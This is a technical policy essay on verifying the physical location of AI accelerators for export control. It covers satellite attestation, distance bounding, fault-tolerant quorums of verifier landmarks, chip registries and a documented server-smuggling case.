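SEAP doesn't measure distance. Rezabek and colleagues consider precise timing impractical over satellite links, where delays vary, and they write that SEAP "cannot provide classical distance-bounding guarantees".

This leaves the protocol open to a simple relay attack. Suppose an operator keeps the enclave in a laboratory on Earth and launches a satellite that carries only a radio. The satellite forwards each station's hello to the laboratory and sends back the enclave's reply. Even if every station is honest and every link is clear, all the stations will endorse an enclave that is still on Earth.

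The relay adds at least 1,000 km to the signal's journey, which takes light about 3 milliseconds. Signing takes 100 to 400 milliseconds, depending on how the board schedules it, so a station wouldn't notice the extra delay. Rezabek and colleagues show that the honest exchange and the relayed one look identical to a station that knows nothing else about the enclave, so their proof that the quorum is safe has to assume that no such relay takes place. A communication window of several minutes leaves plenty of time for a relay, although they argue that one wouldn't fit.

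Faster signing wouldn't solve the problem by itself, because a distance bound can't show that a device is far from the ground. Every ground station is closer to the point directly below a satellite than to the satellite, so a device in a laboratory at that point could delay its replies and appear to be in orbit.

Rezabek and colleagues instead rely on identifiers recorded before launch, such as the security chips' serial numbers and certificates. The stations accept a new key only if the attestation comes from the recorded chips. Another chip could report the same serial number, though, so the stations need to authenticate the recorded chip using a secret that no other chip has. This could be a key that the chip's maker installed or an identity derived from tiny differences in manufacturing. The hardware therefore has to contain a unique secret before launch, even if the satellite's signing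 keys are created in orbit.

The identifiers also don't show that the recorded chips went into space. Rezabek and colleagues trust the operator to register its devices correctly, which is reasonable if the customer mainly fears hackers, but an export regulator suspects the operator itself. A dishonest operator could register a board, leave it in the laboratory and launch a relay in its place, and every identifier would still match. To rule this out, someone independent would have to watch the registered board being installed in the satellite and make sure nobody removed it before launch.

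If the regulator has such a witness, much of the evidence for the location comes from the witness, not the ground stations. A chip that went into orbit will normally stay there until it burns up, so its signature shows that it is in space no matter which station receives it. The stations still provide a public record of the satellite's new key that doesn't depend on the operator's word.

Nobody has yet tested the protocol on a satellite or with an AI accelerator. The prototype used a USB Armory Mk II, a computer the size of a flash drive, and a Raspberry Pi that stood in for the untrusted satellite and passed messages to it. This showed that the enclave and attestation software work on cheap hardware. The figures for orbital passes and radio delays are estimates.

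### Replacing ground stations

Stations will join and leave the group during a satellite's life. When the group changes, the current stations sign a list of the new group's public keys, and the satellites accept the list if it has at least f + 1 signatures. With 20 stations and f = 6, that means 7 signatures. Since at most f stations are corrupt, at least one signature comes from an honest station, and the corrupt stations can't block the change as long as most stations are honest.

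Each honest station also creates a new key for the new group and deletes its old one, so that an adversary who later takes over the station can't use the old key. In an example from Rezabek and colleagues, a group of 30 stations replaces a group of 10 honest ones, and an adversary then takes over the original 10. Most of the current group is still honest, but a newly launched satellite may know only the original 10 keys, and the adversary can stop it from hearing about the change. If the 10 stations had kept their old keys, the adversary could use them to certify the satellite under the old list and keep it from ever joining the real network.

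The low threshold for replacing the group is a weak point. In the example with 20 stations, an adversary would need 11 endorsements to certify a fake satellite directly. But with only 7 corrupt stations, one more than the design allows for, it could appoint a new group made up entirely of its own stations and then certify anything. Requiring 14 signatures to change the group would make this much harder without reducing availability, because the 14 honest stations could still approve a change if the 6 corrupt ones refused to sign.

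### Measuring the distance to a satellite

Other researchers have worked on real distance bounds between satellites and devices on the ground. These could help with sites near a border, such as the one in northern Vietnam, because a satellite can time replies while passing over China. The points beneath several satellites can surround the site on a map, just as servers on the ground can.

*LEO-Range* (Coppola, Mumtaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a radio signal designed to stop an attack that exploits the time each radio symbol takes to transmit. An attacker starts sending its own version before the real symbol arrives, then corrects it after receiving enough of the real one. The signal seems to arrive early, so the device appears closer than it is.

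The signal begins with a public section that the receiver uses to measure the arrival time, then has 200 symbols that depend on a secret key shared by the device and the satellite. An attacker that transmits early has to guess the beginning of each symbol, which introduces errors. The receiver measures these errors and rejects the signal if too few symbols are accurate enough.

Coppola and colleagues proved a limit on how often any attacker could succeed, and then tested how often the receiver would reject honest signals. In each row of the table, an attacker has less than a 2^-20 chance, about one in a million, of shortening the measured distance by more than the amount shown:

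| Conditions | Shortening | Honest signals rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Clear view, satellite high in the sky | 78 m | 3% |
| Clear view, satellite low in the sky | 117 m | 4% |
| Obstructed view, satellite high in the sky | 117 m | 9% |
| Obstructed view, satellite low in the sky | 195 m | 6% |

The tests measured the rejection rates under realistic simulated conditions, by sending signals by cable through a machine that imitates a satellite link. The proof assumes that the device and the satellite are both honest and that a third party carries out the attack.

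LEO-Range also locates only the radio, which the operator could put in Vietnam while the accelerator is in China. To prevent this, the accelerator would have to compute each reply itself. Without a fast-reply circuit, the accelerator's signing time would be too uncertain for a 117-metre limit to be meaningful.

Mumtaz and Singh try to reduce the number of satellites needed for such checks. In TRICK, a receiver makes two timed exchanges with satellites in low orbit and also listens to ordinary GPS or Galileo broadcasts. The receiver needs an accurate clock to use those broadcasts, and an attacker can interfere with the exchange that sets the clock. If the attacker delays a satellite's reply by 1 millisecond, the receiver attributes half the delay to each direction. Its clock is then wrong by half a millisecond, and every navigation satellite appears 150 km closer. The attacker can make the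 receiver calculate almost any position by also delaying some of the broadcasts.

TRICK adds two travel times, one between the receiver and the low satellite and the other from a navigation satellite to the receiver. The clock error makes the first time too long by half a millisecond and the second too short by the same amount, so it cancels out in the sum. Added delay can only increase the sum. In a simulated attack, an ordinary receiver in Paris calculated that it was in Zurich. TRICK detected the attack because its distances were inconsistent by about 30 km, above the alarm threshold of 50 metres.

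That protects a ship's navigator from a hostile transmitter, but a regulator has to guard against the operator, who could keep a properly working TRICK receiver in Johor while running the accelerator in Shenzhen. Mumtaz and Singh also warn that relying on one trusted satellite is risky, and they leave spreading that trust over several to future work.

Timing could also help show that an enclave is in orbit, because a satellite moves much faster than anything on the ground. Suppose two stations 4,500 km apart take measurements ten minutes apart, and each shows that the same key was within 1,000 km of it. The device holding the key must have travelled at least 2,500 km in that time, a speed of at least 15,000 km/h. No aircraft can fly that fast, and a relay could only make the distances look longer. For this to work, the enclave would have to sign within about 3 milliseconds, but Space Fabric's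 board takes at least 100.

*CLIF* (2026) proposes a related check that compares a satellite's measured distance and speed with those predicted from its published orbit. This can reveal a transmitter on the wrong satellite, but not a satellite in the right orbit that is relaying messages to a laboratory.

### Which country an orbiting accelerator belongs to

AI computing in orbit is still mostly prototypes and plans. Google launched a satellite with four of its TPU chips on 1 October 2026, according to *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026). The satellite had returned its first AI response by the end of the month, as announced in *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (Beals, 2026).

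Nvidia is planning a much larger system, Kyber Galaxy, which it unveiled on 1 December. It is a version of Nvidia's Vera Rubin computing platform, redesigned for space with SpaceX (Jewett, 2026, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*). Each system has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and the first launch is due in 2027, according to *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth orbit* (Udinmwen, 2026). SpaceX will install the systems in its Starmind satellites, and other companies' spacecraft may use them too, according to *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026).

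An accelerator in orbit isn't in any country, so a regulator has to determine which state has jurisdiction over it. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registered a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it wherever it flies. A chip on a US-registered satellite is therefore still under US jurisdiction when it passes over China. A distance bound can't show which state registered the satellite.

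The state that registers a satellite must have launched it, arranged the launch, or provided the territory or launch site. If several states qualify, they agree on which one will register it. *Europe and UAE plan $1 billion orbital data center* (Amir, 2026) describes a planned $1 billion network of 50 AI satellites with financing from the United Arab Emirates and a base in France. The UAE, France and the country that provides the launch site might all qualify to register those satellites.

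Under long-standing US export rules, launching something into space isn't an export, although transferring a satellite's registration, control or ownership to a foreigner can be one. The June text of the Chip Security Act covers accelerators exported to, or moved within, a foreign country, and it is unclear how that would apply in orbit. A regulator would need a record of which chips are on which satellite, which state registered it and who controls it. SEAP could help show which satellite a chip is on, but an operator with 50 satellites could let a chip on one answer through another. Linking a chip to a satellite would again depend on someone having checked the chips before launch.

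### Which assumptions hold in a data centre on Earth

A regulator can't simply use SEAP to check the data centre in Johor, because the operator controls much of what the protocol assumes is out of reach:

| What SEAP assumes | Does it hold in Johor? |
|---|---|
| At most f verifiers are corrupt | It can, if one adversary can't compromise them together |
| The adversary can intercept only a few links at once | No, the operator controls the cables into the building |
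| Each interception lasts a minimum time before the adversary can switch | This doesn't help, because the operator can intercept every link all the time |
| Nobody relays messages to an enclave elsewhere | No, the operator can relay them to Shenzhen |
| Nobody has physical access to the hardware | No, the operator owns it |
| Someone has correctly registered the device | It can, but the operator can move a registered chip |

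Distance bounds make up for two of the failures, because intercepting or relaying messages only makes the chip appear further away. The quorum therefore no longer has to allow for intercepted links, and falls from f + 2c + 1 to f + 1.

Timing measurements don't protect against an operator with physical access to the hardware. Space Fabric leaves the connection between its processor and security chips unencrypted because nobody can reach it in orbit. In Johor, the operator could attach a probe to such a connection. If the operator extracted the device key this way, honest verifiers would be locating only a copy of the key.

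The signed endorsements would work just as well for a chip on the ground. Each verifier could sign the chip's public key, the round-trip time and the date, and the servers around Johor could all finish within seconds instead of 12 hours. Anyone could then apply the f + 1 rule to the signed measurements. Under a treaty, each side could count them itself without trusting a coordinator chosen by the other, but both would still have to agree on how many signers might be lying.

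## Choosing verifiers that do not fail together

The number f is meant to be the most verifiers an adversary could control, but an adversary may take over many verifiers at once. Suppose the regulator rents 12 landmarks around Johor, four from each of three cloud companies, and sets f to 3, so that four endorsements are enough to accept a location. Someone who breaks into one of the companies then controls four landmarks, enough to get a chip in Shenzhen accepted as being in Johor.

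Renting more landmarks from the same companies wouldn't help. If the regulator rented ten from each, an adversary who broke into one company would get all ten of its landmarks. A failure domain is a set of landmarks that one event or one adversary can compromise together, and the regulator has to identify these domains before it can choose f.

### Listing the groups that may fail

Malkhi and Reiter (1998), in *Byzantine quorum systems*, replaced the single number f with a list of every set of servers that might be faulty at the same time. The designer writes this list and assumes that one of these "fail-prone" sets contains all the faulty servers. Servers might belong to the same set because they are near each other, have the same administrator, or run the same hardware and software. Listing every possible set of f servers is equivalent to the usual assumption that any f may fail.

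Two rules for location checks follow from this definition:

- **Safety:** accept a location only if its endorsers don't all fit inside one fail-prone set. At least one endorser is then honest.
- **Availability:** no two fail-prone sets may contain all the close verifiers between them. Otherwise, if one set refused to endorse an honest chip, everyone left would fit inside the other set, and their endorsements wouldn't be enough.

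When any f verifiers may fail, these rules require f + 1 endorsements and 2f + 1 close verifiers. Malkhi and Reiter require more servers, over 4f in general and over 3f for signed data, because they were designing storage for data that changes. Unlike a location check, such storage has to give readers the latest version, so the servers a reader asks must overlap with the ones that saved it.

For the 12 landmarks, the list has three sets, one for each cloud. Endorsements must come from at least two clouds, and two endorsements are enough. The regulator could also have set f to 4 and required five endorsements, since five landmarks can't all be in one cloud. The list is more useful than this threshold where few landmarks are close to the site, because it requires only two endorsements instead of five.

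The list can also be wrong, as this one would be if someone bribed the people who run one landmark in each of two clouds. A more cautious regulator could list each cloud together with any one landmark outside it. Every accepted location would then need at least two endorsers from outside each cloud. One endorser from each of the three clouds would be enough, as would two from each of two clouds.

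### What landmarks have in common

Landmarks in different clouds may still run the same timing program. If they all do, one flaw can compromise all of them, and no rule is safe. Two programs aren't enough either, because the landmarks running one and those running the other together make up the whole network. The regulator needs at least three independently written programs, just as it needs at least three clouds.

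It also has to spread the programs across the clouds. With nine landmarks, it could use three clouds and three programs and give each landmark a different combination. If any two clouds, any two programs, or one of each then failed, at least three landmarks would be unaffected.

A cloud company can falsify a time without altering the timing program. Meyer zum Felde, Reding and Lux (2023) point out in *D-GATE* that someone can change a computer's clock or pause a virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a shared server). If the landmark's clock stops during a pause, the cloud company can pause the landmark while a reply travels from Shenzhen, and the landmark will report 2 milliseconds even though its software is working correctly. To prevent this, the landmark needs a counter that the cloud company can't stop, or a machine of its own.

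A shared time service is less of a problem, because a landmark can measure a short interval with its own counter. But if the landmark's program subtracts two readings of the ordinary clock instead, the service could shorten the measured interval by setting the clock back between them.

Landmarks can also fail together if they rely on the same certificate issuer. If one authority certifies all the landmarks, whoever controls it can certify enough fake ones to reach any quorum. A list of landmark keys that only a quorum can change prevents this. The chip maker issues the certificates for the device keys. If someone stole its signing key, they could make an ordinary computer in Johor look like a genuine accelerator, and every honest landmark would endorse it.

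Shared cables affect availability but not safety, provided the regulator converts time to distance at the speed of light. The regulator therefore needs a second list, of landmarks that may become unreachable together. Suppose eight of the 12 landmarks reach Johor through one cable and one cloud provider runs the other four. If the cable breaks, only that provider's landmarks can endorse an honest chip, which isn't enough for a quorum.

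### Who could run the landmarks

The choice of operator for the landmarks decides both what fails together and who might want to lie:

| Who runs the landmarks | What one failure can compromise | Possible reason to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | All its landmarks, and the device keys too | Evidence of smuggling could lead to tighter limits on its sales |
| Exporter | All of that company's landmarks | It may be liable if it learns that a customer is smuggling |
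| Accredited auditor | All of that firm's landmarks, or several firms' if the accreditation office is corrupt | The company it checks may be paying it |
| Regulator's government | Everything its agencies run, and perhaps its country's cloud companies | It could falsely accuse a rival |
| Host government | Every landmark it can physically reach | It wants to protect its data-centre industry |
| Embassies | All the embassies of one state | They serve that state's foreign policy |
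| Treaty body | Everything its central office runs | Powerful members may put pressure on it |

Nvidia's optional location software is now a finished service called Fleet Intelligence, which still relies partly on communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). When Nvidia announced the software in December 2025, it said its GPUs contain no tracking hardware or kill switches. In May 2026, Nvidia explained that a program on the GPUs' server reports to Nvidia's cloud, and that the GPUs sign evidence about their firmware, which another Nvidia service checks. These checks work on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, but not on the H100's generation.

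Fleet Intelligence had been optional, but on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use it (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs.

Nvidia makes the chips, certifies their keys, wrote the monitoring program and runs the servers that receive the results. These form one failure domain, however many servers Nvidia adds. Martin describes growing US government scrutiny of the company's export compliance, which gives Nvidia reason both to catch smugglers and to play down how many it missed. A regulator could treat Nvidia as one endorser among several. Other landmarks could time the same signed replies, and would depend on Nvidia only for the chip and its certificate.

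Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS periodically ask exporters or chip owners to start a check with the nearest landmark, which would amount to a quorum of one.

Under US rules, exporters such as chip makers and server builders aren't responsible for what a reseller does unless they know it intends to divert the chips, but they must investigate warning signs. An exporter that ran landmarks would be collecting warning signs about its own customers, which it would then have to investigate. Its staff may also be involved in diversion. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China.

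Independent auditors would avoid some of these conflicts, but BIS has no system for accrediting them yet. Three auditing firms that all rent landmarks from the same cloud would not count as three failure domains.

Host governments have a new reason to make their data centres look compliant. In November 2026, BIS issued rules requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, countries where it considers diversion more likely. A government that wants its companies to get those licences might prefer not to find smuggled chips.

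Avellar and Grunewald suggest that owners could hand over randomly chosen chips at US embassies within 24 to 48 hours. Embassies could also house landmarks. International law forbids the host country's police from entering an embassy without permission, so the host country could cut or slow the landmark's connection but would find it harder to tamper with the landmark itself. If the site in northern Vietnam is near Hanoi, landmarks in several countries' embassies there would be close to it but outside Vietnam's control.

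The failure domains also depend on who is relying on the check. If the three cloud companies around Johor are all American, the US government might be able to order all three to lie. That doesn't matter to a US regulator checking for smuggled chips, because its own government would be giving the order. But if China were relying on the check under a treaty, all 12 landmarks would be one failure domain.

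### Two blocs or three

Suppose two rival blocs agree to limit large training runs, and each runs half of the landmarks. Either might cheat, so the fail-prone sets are the two blocs, and together they contain every landmark. No rule can then be both safe and available. A third bloc solves the problem if at most one of the three cheats:

| Blocs | Endorsements required | Can a cheat approve its own site? | Can one bloc block an honest site? |
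|---|---|---|---|
| Two | One bloc | Yes | No |
| Two | Both blocs | No | Yes |
| Three | One bloc | Yes | No |
| Three | Two blocs | No | No |
| Three | All three blocs | No | Yes |

Giving each of two blocs a hundred more landmarks would change nothing, because the extra landmarks would belong to the same two failure domains.

The third bloc must be independent of both rivals. If either rival might secretly control it, each rival forms a fail-prone set with the third bloc. The only safe rule is then to require endorsements from both rivals, which gives each a veto again. A neutral organisation therefore doesn't solve the problem if either rival could bribe its staff.

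Instead of seeking a joint verdict, two blocs could each check the other's accelerators with landmarks they control and draw their own conclusions. That protects each side from being fooled, but neither could prove a violation to anyone else. An accelerator's signature shows that it replied, not how long it took, so a bloc that received a reply in 2 milliseconds could claim that the reply took 40. This arrangement might be enough for a treaty that lets a dissatisfied party withdraw, but not for one that imposes penalties based on shared evidence.

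### Drawing verifiers at random

The regulator could make bribery harder by choosing different landmarks for each check. Suppose 30 landmarks are close enough to check a site and 6 of them are corrupt. For each check, the regulator draws 7 at random and accepts the location if at least 4 endorse it.

Let C(a, b) be the number of ways to choose b things from a. The probability of drawing exactly k corrupt landmarks is:

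C(6, k) × C(24, 7 − k) / C(30, 7)

Adding the results for k = 4, 5 and 6 gives 32,040 out of 2,035,800 possible draws, or about 1.6%. A chip in Shenzhen would pass about one check in 64, and two checks in a row about once in 4,000 attempts. But if the operator could blame each failure on a bad connection and ask for a new draw, it would have about a 15% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, so the regulator has to count failed checks.

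Landmarks in the same cloud can be corrupted together. If the 30 landmarks are spread evenly over three clouds and one cloud is corrupt, the draw contains a corrupt majority 14% of the time. The regulator can prevent this by drawing no more than three landmarks from any cloud.

It could also use all 30 landmarks every time. If at most six are corrupt, requiring seven endorsements is safe because at least one must come from an honest landmark, and the 24 honest landmarks can easily supply all seven. Pings are cheap, so sampling fewer landmarks saves little money.

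### When only a few verifiers are close enough

Random selection helps much less near a border. Suppose only five of the 30 landmarks are close enough to the site in northern Vietnam to rule out China. Tolerating one liar requires at least three of these five, but a random draw of seven from all 30 includes three or more of them only about 7% of the time.

The regulator could instead draw three of the five nearby landmarks at random and accept the majority's verdict. If two of the five are corrupt, both will be in the draw 30% of the time and can approve a smuggled chip. Using all five and requiring three endorsements would be safe.

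The closest landmarks may also be in the country being checked. IAPS notes that landmarks inside China would locate chips more precisely, but China's military could get physical access to those landmarks. IAPS also cites a 2021 experiment by Jiang and colleagues, in which an adversary who controlled a third of the landmarks moved the calculated location by about 700 km. An error of that size wouldn't make a chip in Hainan appear to be in Malaysia, but it could easily make one appear to be on the other side of the China-Vietnam border.

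Landmarks abroad can't always replace the ones inside the country. Suppose a treaty covers a data centre 800 km from the nearest border. Even through straight fibre, a reply to a landmark just across that border takes 8 milliseconds, which shows only that the accelerator is within 1,200 km of the landmark. It could be at another site hundreds of kilometres from the data centre.

A treaty that requires more precision needs landmarks inside the country. If the state could make all of them report false measurements, they would form one fail-prone set and no quorum rule would be safe. Taking them offline would be much easier, but the state would gain nothing because its own data centre would then fail the check. So the state's control over power and cables matters less than whether it can secretly tamper with other parties' landmarks.

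### Inspecting and sealing the landmarks

Inspectors can confirm the locations of landmarks far more easily than those of accelerators, because there are far fewer landmarks. IAPS estimates that several dozen would be enough for the whole world. Its plan uses a single landmark for some cities and regions close to restricted countries, so tolerating one landmark that reports false measurements would take at least three times as many in those places.

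An inspector has to check that the landmark's signing key is inside the box, because the box might be an empty copy that passes messages to the real landmark elsewhere. The inspector can disconnect the box from the network and ask it to sign a fresh random number. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly used a similar deception, showing inspectors replica servers with copied labels.

The inspector can then seal the box. Avellar and Grunewald describe how the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear material with cameras in containers that reveal tampering. For data centres, they also recommend placing each camera in view of a second, so that the second records anyone who interferes with the first. Inspectors could protect landmarks in the same way.

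A seal reveals tampering only when someone inspects it. If the state opened a landmark the day after an inspection, the landmark could send false reports until the next one. A box that erases its signing key when opened would give better protection, because the landmark could then sign nothing until an inspector replaced it.

### Landmarks that check each other

Between inspections, landmarks can time each other to confirm that they are still close together. Meyer zum Felde and colleagues tested the timing from a data centre in Paris. At light speed, their results give these limits:

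| Other data centre | Actual distance | Round-trip time | Distance limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, same cluster | Very close | 0.668 ms | 100 km |
| Madrid | 1,052 km | 18.5 ms | 2,775 km |
| Northern Virginia | about 6,338 km | 76.6 ms | 11,490 km |

A landmark in Madrid could move a long way without a landmark in Paris detecting it, so each landmark needs neighbours much closer than that. The distance limits also get looser with each step along a chain of neighbours. If one landmark is within 100 km of an inspected one, and a second is within 100 km of the first, the second could be up to 200 km from the inspected one.

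Landmarks in one failure domain can't reliably verify each other's positions. If one company kept four landmarks in Shenzhen that were supposed to be around Johor, they would still reply to each other quickly, and only landmarks outside the group would detect the problem. A landmark's position therefore needs endorsements that pass the same safety rule as an accelerator's, and some of the endorsers must be at places that inspectors have confirmed.

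D-GATE, the system that Meyer zum Felde and colleagues designed, builds these measurements into a mesh of reference computers called GeoClients. They wanted to let a company share data with another company's server while making sure that the server stayed in an agreed country. Each GeoClient runs inside a secure enclave and regularly records its shortest delays to the others. At least one must be at a place the data's owner knows. A check works like this:

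1. The server proves to the data's owner that it is running the approved software in a secure enclave.
2. The owner chooses which GeoClients the server must contact.
3. Each GeoClient proves that it is running the right software, then exchanges repeated pings with the server.
4. The GeoClient signs a report containing the shortest delay, its current time and its recent delays to nearby GeoClients.
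5. The server's enclave releases its results only if the reports satisfy the owner's limits on location and time.

The reports let the owner check the server and the GeoClients together. If someone moves a GeoClient, its delays to its neighbours are likely to change. Letting the owner choose which GeoClients to use also makes it harder for the server's operator to prepare a fast private connection to the ones chosen, although this helps little if only a few are nearby.

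Secure enclaves add some uncertainty, which repeating the pings reduces. With AMD's enclaves, the spread in the shortest delay corresponded to 257 km after 10 pings and 61 km after 10,000. With Intel's, it fell from 50 km to 12 km. The 20 pings that IAPS suggests might therefore be too few for a landmark that runs in an enclave, at least near a border.

Meyer zum Felde and colleagues tested only a simple client and server, so they haven't shown how well a large mesh would detect a GeoClient that had moved. They argue that more participants would make the mesh safer, and suggest requiring every user to run a GeoClient. But a smuggler could also join, with as many machines as they could afford. The enclaves would make those machines run the right software, but wouldn't make them independent of each other.

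The design also assumes that nobody breaks the enclaves. If an operator extracted the keys that an enclave uses to prove its identity, the operator could run false GeoClients that looked genuine. A flaw in Intel's or AMD's enclave design could affect every GeoClient that uses that design. A mesh with only these two designs has the same problem as a treaty with two blocs, because the two fail-prone sets together include every GeoClient. The mesh would need a third enclave design, or a third group of landmarks that relied on inspectors and seals instead.

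## Registering accelerators and their keys

Honest verifiers can agree on where a key was used, but they can't tell whether the key is still inside the accelerator. To learn anything about the accelerator, the regulator needs a register that lists each chip with its key, its owner and the site the owner has declared.

A register of accelerators that was correct on the day of sale may be wrong a year later. The operator in Johor will have the chips in its own building for years, and it can swap labels, move chips between servers or try to extract the keys. A satellite's register only has to be right at launch, because nobody can touch the hardware afterwards.

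### Five kinds of error

Suppose the company in Johor has bought 2,000 accelerators and wants to send some of them to Shenzhen without failing a check. It could take advantage of five kinds of error in the register:

| Error | Would timing reveal it? | Would a search for duplicates? | Would an inventory? | Would an inspection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chip is missing from the register | No | No | Yes, if production records are complete | Only if inspectors find the chip |
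| The declared site is wrong | Yes, if the chip is far enough away | No | Sometimes, from shipping records | Yes |
| Two chips have the same key in the register | No | Yes | No | Yes, if each chip has to sign |
| Another machine holds a copy of the key | No | Only if both copies answer | No | Only if inspectors test the hardware itself |
| A replica or broken chip stands in for a real one | Yes, because it can't sign | Only if a serial number appears twice | No | Only if inspectors switch it on |

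Timing can't find a missing chip because verifiers challenge only the keys on their list. The regulator has to find it by counting. For each model of chip, the following should be true:

chips made = unsold + in transit + at declared sites + retired

If a chip maker has produced 10,000 chips, and the register shows 1,500 unsold, 500 in transit, 7,700 at declared sites and 40 retired, then 260 are missing. The count doesn't show who has them. It also depends on the chip maker reporting its production honestly.

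If a chip is registered to a building in Johor but is really in Shenzhen, the error is easy to detect. It is harder to detect if the chip is in another building in Johor. That error could still matter to a regulator that approved one owner's building but not the neighbour's.

If the register lists the same key for two serial numbers, one chip in Johor can answer the verifiers for both while the other goes to Shenzhen. A computer can quickly find repeated keys if all the records are in one place. If two governments kept separate registers and never compared them, the same key could appear once in each without anyone noticing. Avellar and Grunewald want a central registry partly so that officials can compare reports and notice such inconsistencies.

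A copied key is much harder to detect, because the operator has no reason to let the accelerator in Shenzhen respond. The register would show one key at one site, and every check would pass.

The operator could also claim that the chips in Shenzhen are broken and cannot answer. The regulator can compare such claims with normal failure rates. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs at a US supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, the company in Johor would lose about nine of its 2,000 chips each year. If it reported 100 broken chips, the regulator should ask to see them and check that they are the chips on the list.

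### The replicas in the Super Micro case

According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from a US manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, falsely claiming to be their final user. It allegedly had many of them repackaged in unmarked boxes and sent on to China. The manufacturer is widely believed to be Super Micro, which points out that it isn't a defendant.

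The conspirators allegedly filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working replica servers. Prosecutors say they showed some of these to the manufacturer's auditors in August 2025 and reused some of the same ones for a Commerce Department inspection. Before that inspection, two of the men allegedly used a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes. A surveillance camera recorded them. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

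One of the three defendants, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (AsiaOne, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). According to the indictment, he helped stage the replicas in December 2025 and lied to a Commerce officer. Super Micro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw denies the charges against him (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

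Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors use serial numbers as a quick first check and then have a working chip prove its identity cryptographically, because a replica can carry any label but can't produce the right signature. The inspectors should choose the servers themselves, connect them to their own isolated equipment and check the signatures against the registered keys. They wouldn't have to test every server. If a tenth of the servers in a warehouse were replicas, a random sample of 30 would have only about a 4% chance of missing them all.

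Timing alone might not have caught this deception, because the servers were supposedly in storage. Avellar and Grunewald point out that a chip can't respond to a landmark until someone installs it and connects it to a network. A smuggler could therefore keep chips listed as "in storage" indefinitely.

The register could set a deadline for the first successful check, but it would have to be short. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. If buyers had 60 days to install their servers, a shipment that size could disappear before the regulator noticed. The regulator could have the buyer plug in each server within a few days of delivery, get one timed reply from every chip and then put the server into storage. The regulator would have to repeat the check from time to time, because someone could move the server the next day.

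### What the existing records contain

The US government already has some of the information it would need. Exporters file the details of each shipment electronically before it leaves, and BIS can see these filings. BIS also has the quantities and end users named in licence applications. Avellar and Grunewald note that these records show how many chips a company has received over time, but not how many it still has. A company that bought 2,000 chips and sold 500 would still appear to have 2,000.

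The general record-keeping rules don't require exporters to keep inventory logs. Data Center Validated End Users, companies that the US government has approved in advance to receive controlled chips, must keep them and report to BIS every six months. These logs come closest to the register that a location check needs, but the data centre writes them itself. If it sold a chip the day after sending a report, BIS wouldn't learn of the sale from the log for another six months, and might never learn of it if the data centre falsified the log.

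Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS set up a central registry of chips' serial numbers and owners, ideally covering those that companies re-export from one foreign country to another. Foreign governments and resellers would have to cooperate, and some may not. IAPS also recommends combining timing with a central registry. Both proposals would need to add public keys, because verifiers can't check a signature against a serial number.

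Commerce could build such a registry from the optional record in the Chip Security Act. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, the bill would also let Commerce require licence holders to supply the data. The bill's Senate text would require licence holders to report promptly if they obtained "credible information" that a chip was not at its licensed location or had gone to a different user. These reports would help correct entries that someone already suspected were wrong, but the rule wouldn't make companies look for errors.

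By contrast, the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says companies would control the whole verification process and tell the government only after confirming that someone had diverted a chip. This might reassure customers who worry about surveillance. But if the government never saw the full list of chips, it couldn't count them or search for duplicate keys, and it would learn of a missing chip only if the company chose to look for it.

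### Who should make the entries

Each of the possible registrars knows something that the others don't:

| Registrar | What it knows directly | What it may not know or may misreport |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Which key is in which chip | Where the chip goes after the first sale |
| Server builder | Which chips are in which server, and who bought the server | Whether the buyer is the real user |
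| Exporter | What it shipped, when and to which address | What happens after delivery |
| Data-centre owner | Where its chips are today | It may lie about all of this |
| Government | What its inspectors have seen | Nearly everything else |

The chip maker is the obvious choice to record keys, since it handles every chip before any smuggler can. It already does much of this work. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, which covers chips that run secure enclaves, describes an attestation service that receives a database of public keys and chip details collected during manufacturing. When a chip signs a report about its firmware, the service looks for a matching key in that database.

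But many parties may handle a chip afterwards. Flashbots counts as many as ten that might get access to one. Nvidia can't know from its own records that a reseller in Malaysia has sold a server to someone else.

Server builders could fill part of this gap because they know which chips they put into each server. But two of the three people charged in the Super Micro case worked for the company. In August 2026, Taiwan indicted nine people for allegedly helping to forge documents that covered up server exports to China. Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026) quotes an Ars Technica story that reports they include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Super Micro employees. The Taiwanese case involves Nvidia's B300 GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*.

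A regulator could divide registration among several parties. The chip maker could sign the entry linking a key to a chip, and the server builder could sign the entry linking the chip to a server. The seller and buyer would both sign the entry for each sale. The final owner would declare the site, and verifiers and inspectors would check it. Nobody could then change the whole record alone, and if an entry turned out to be false, the regulator would know who had signed it.

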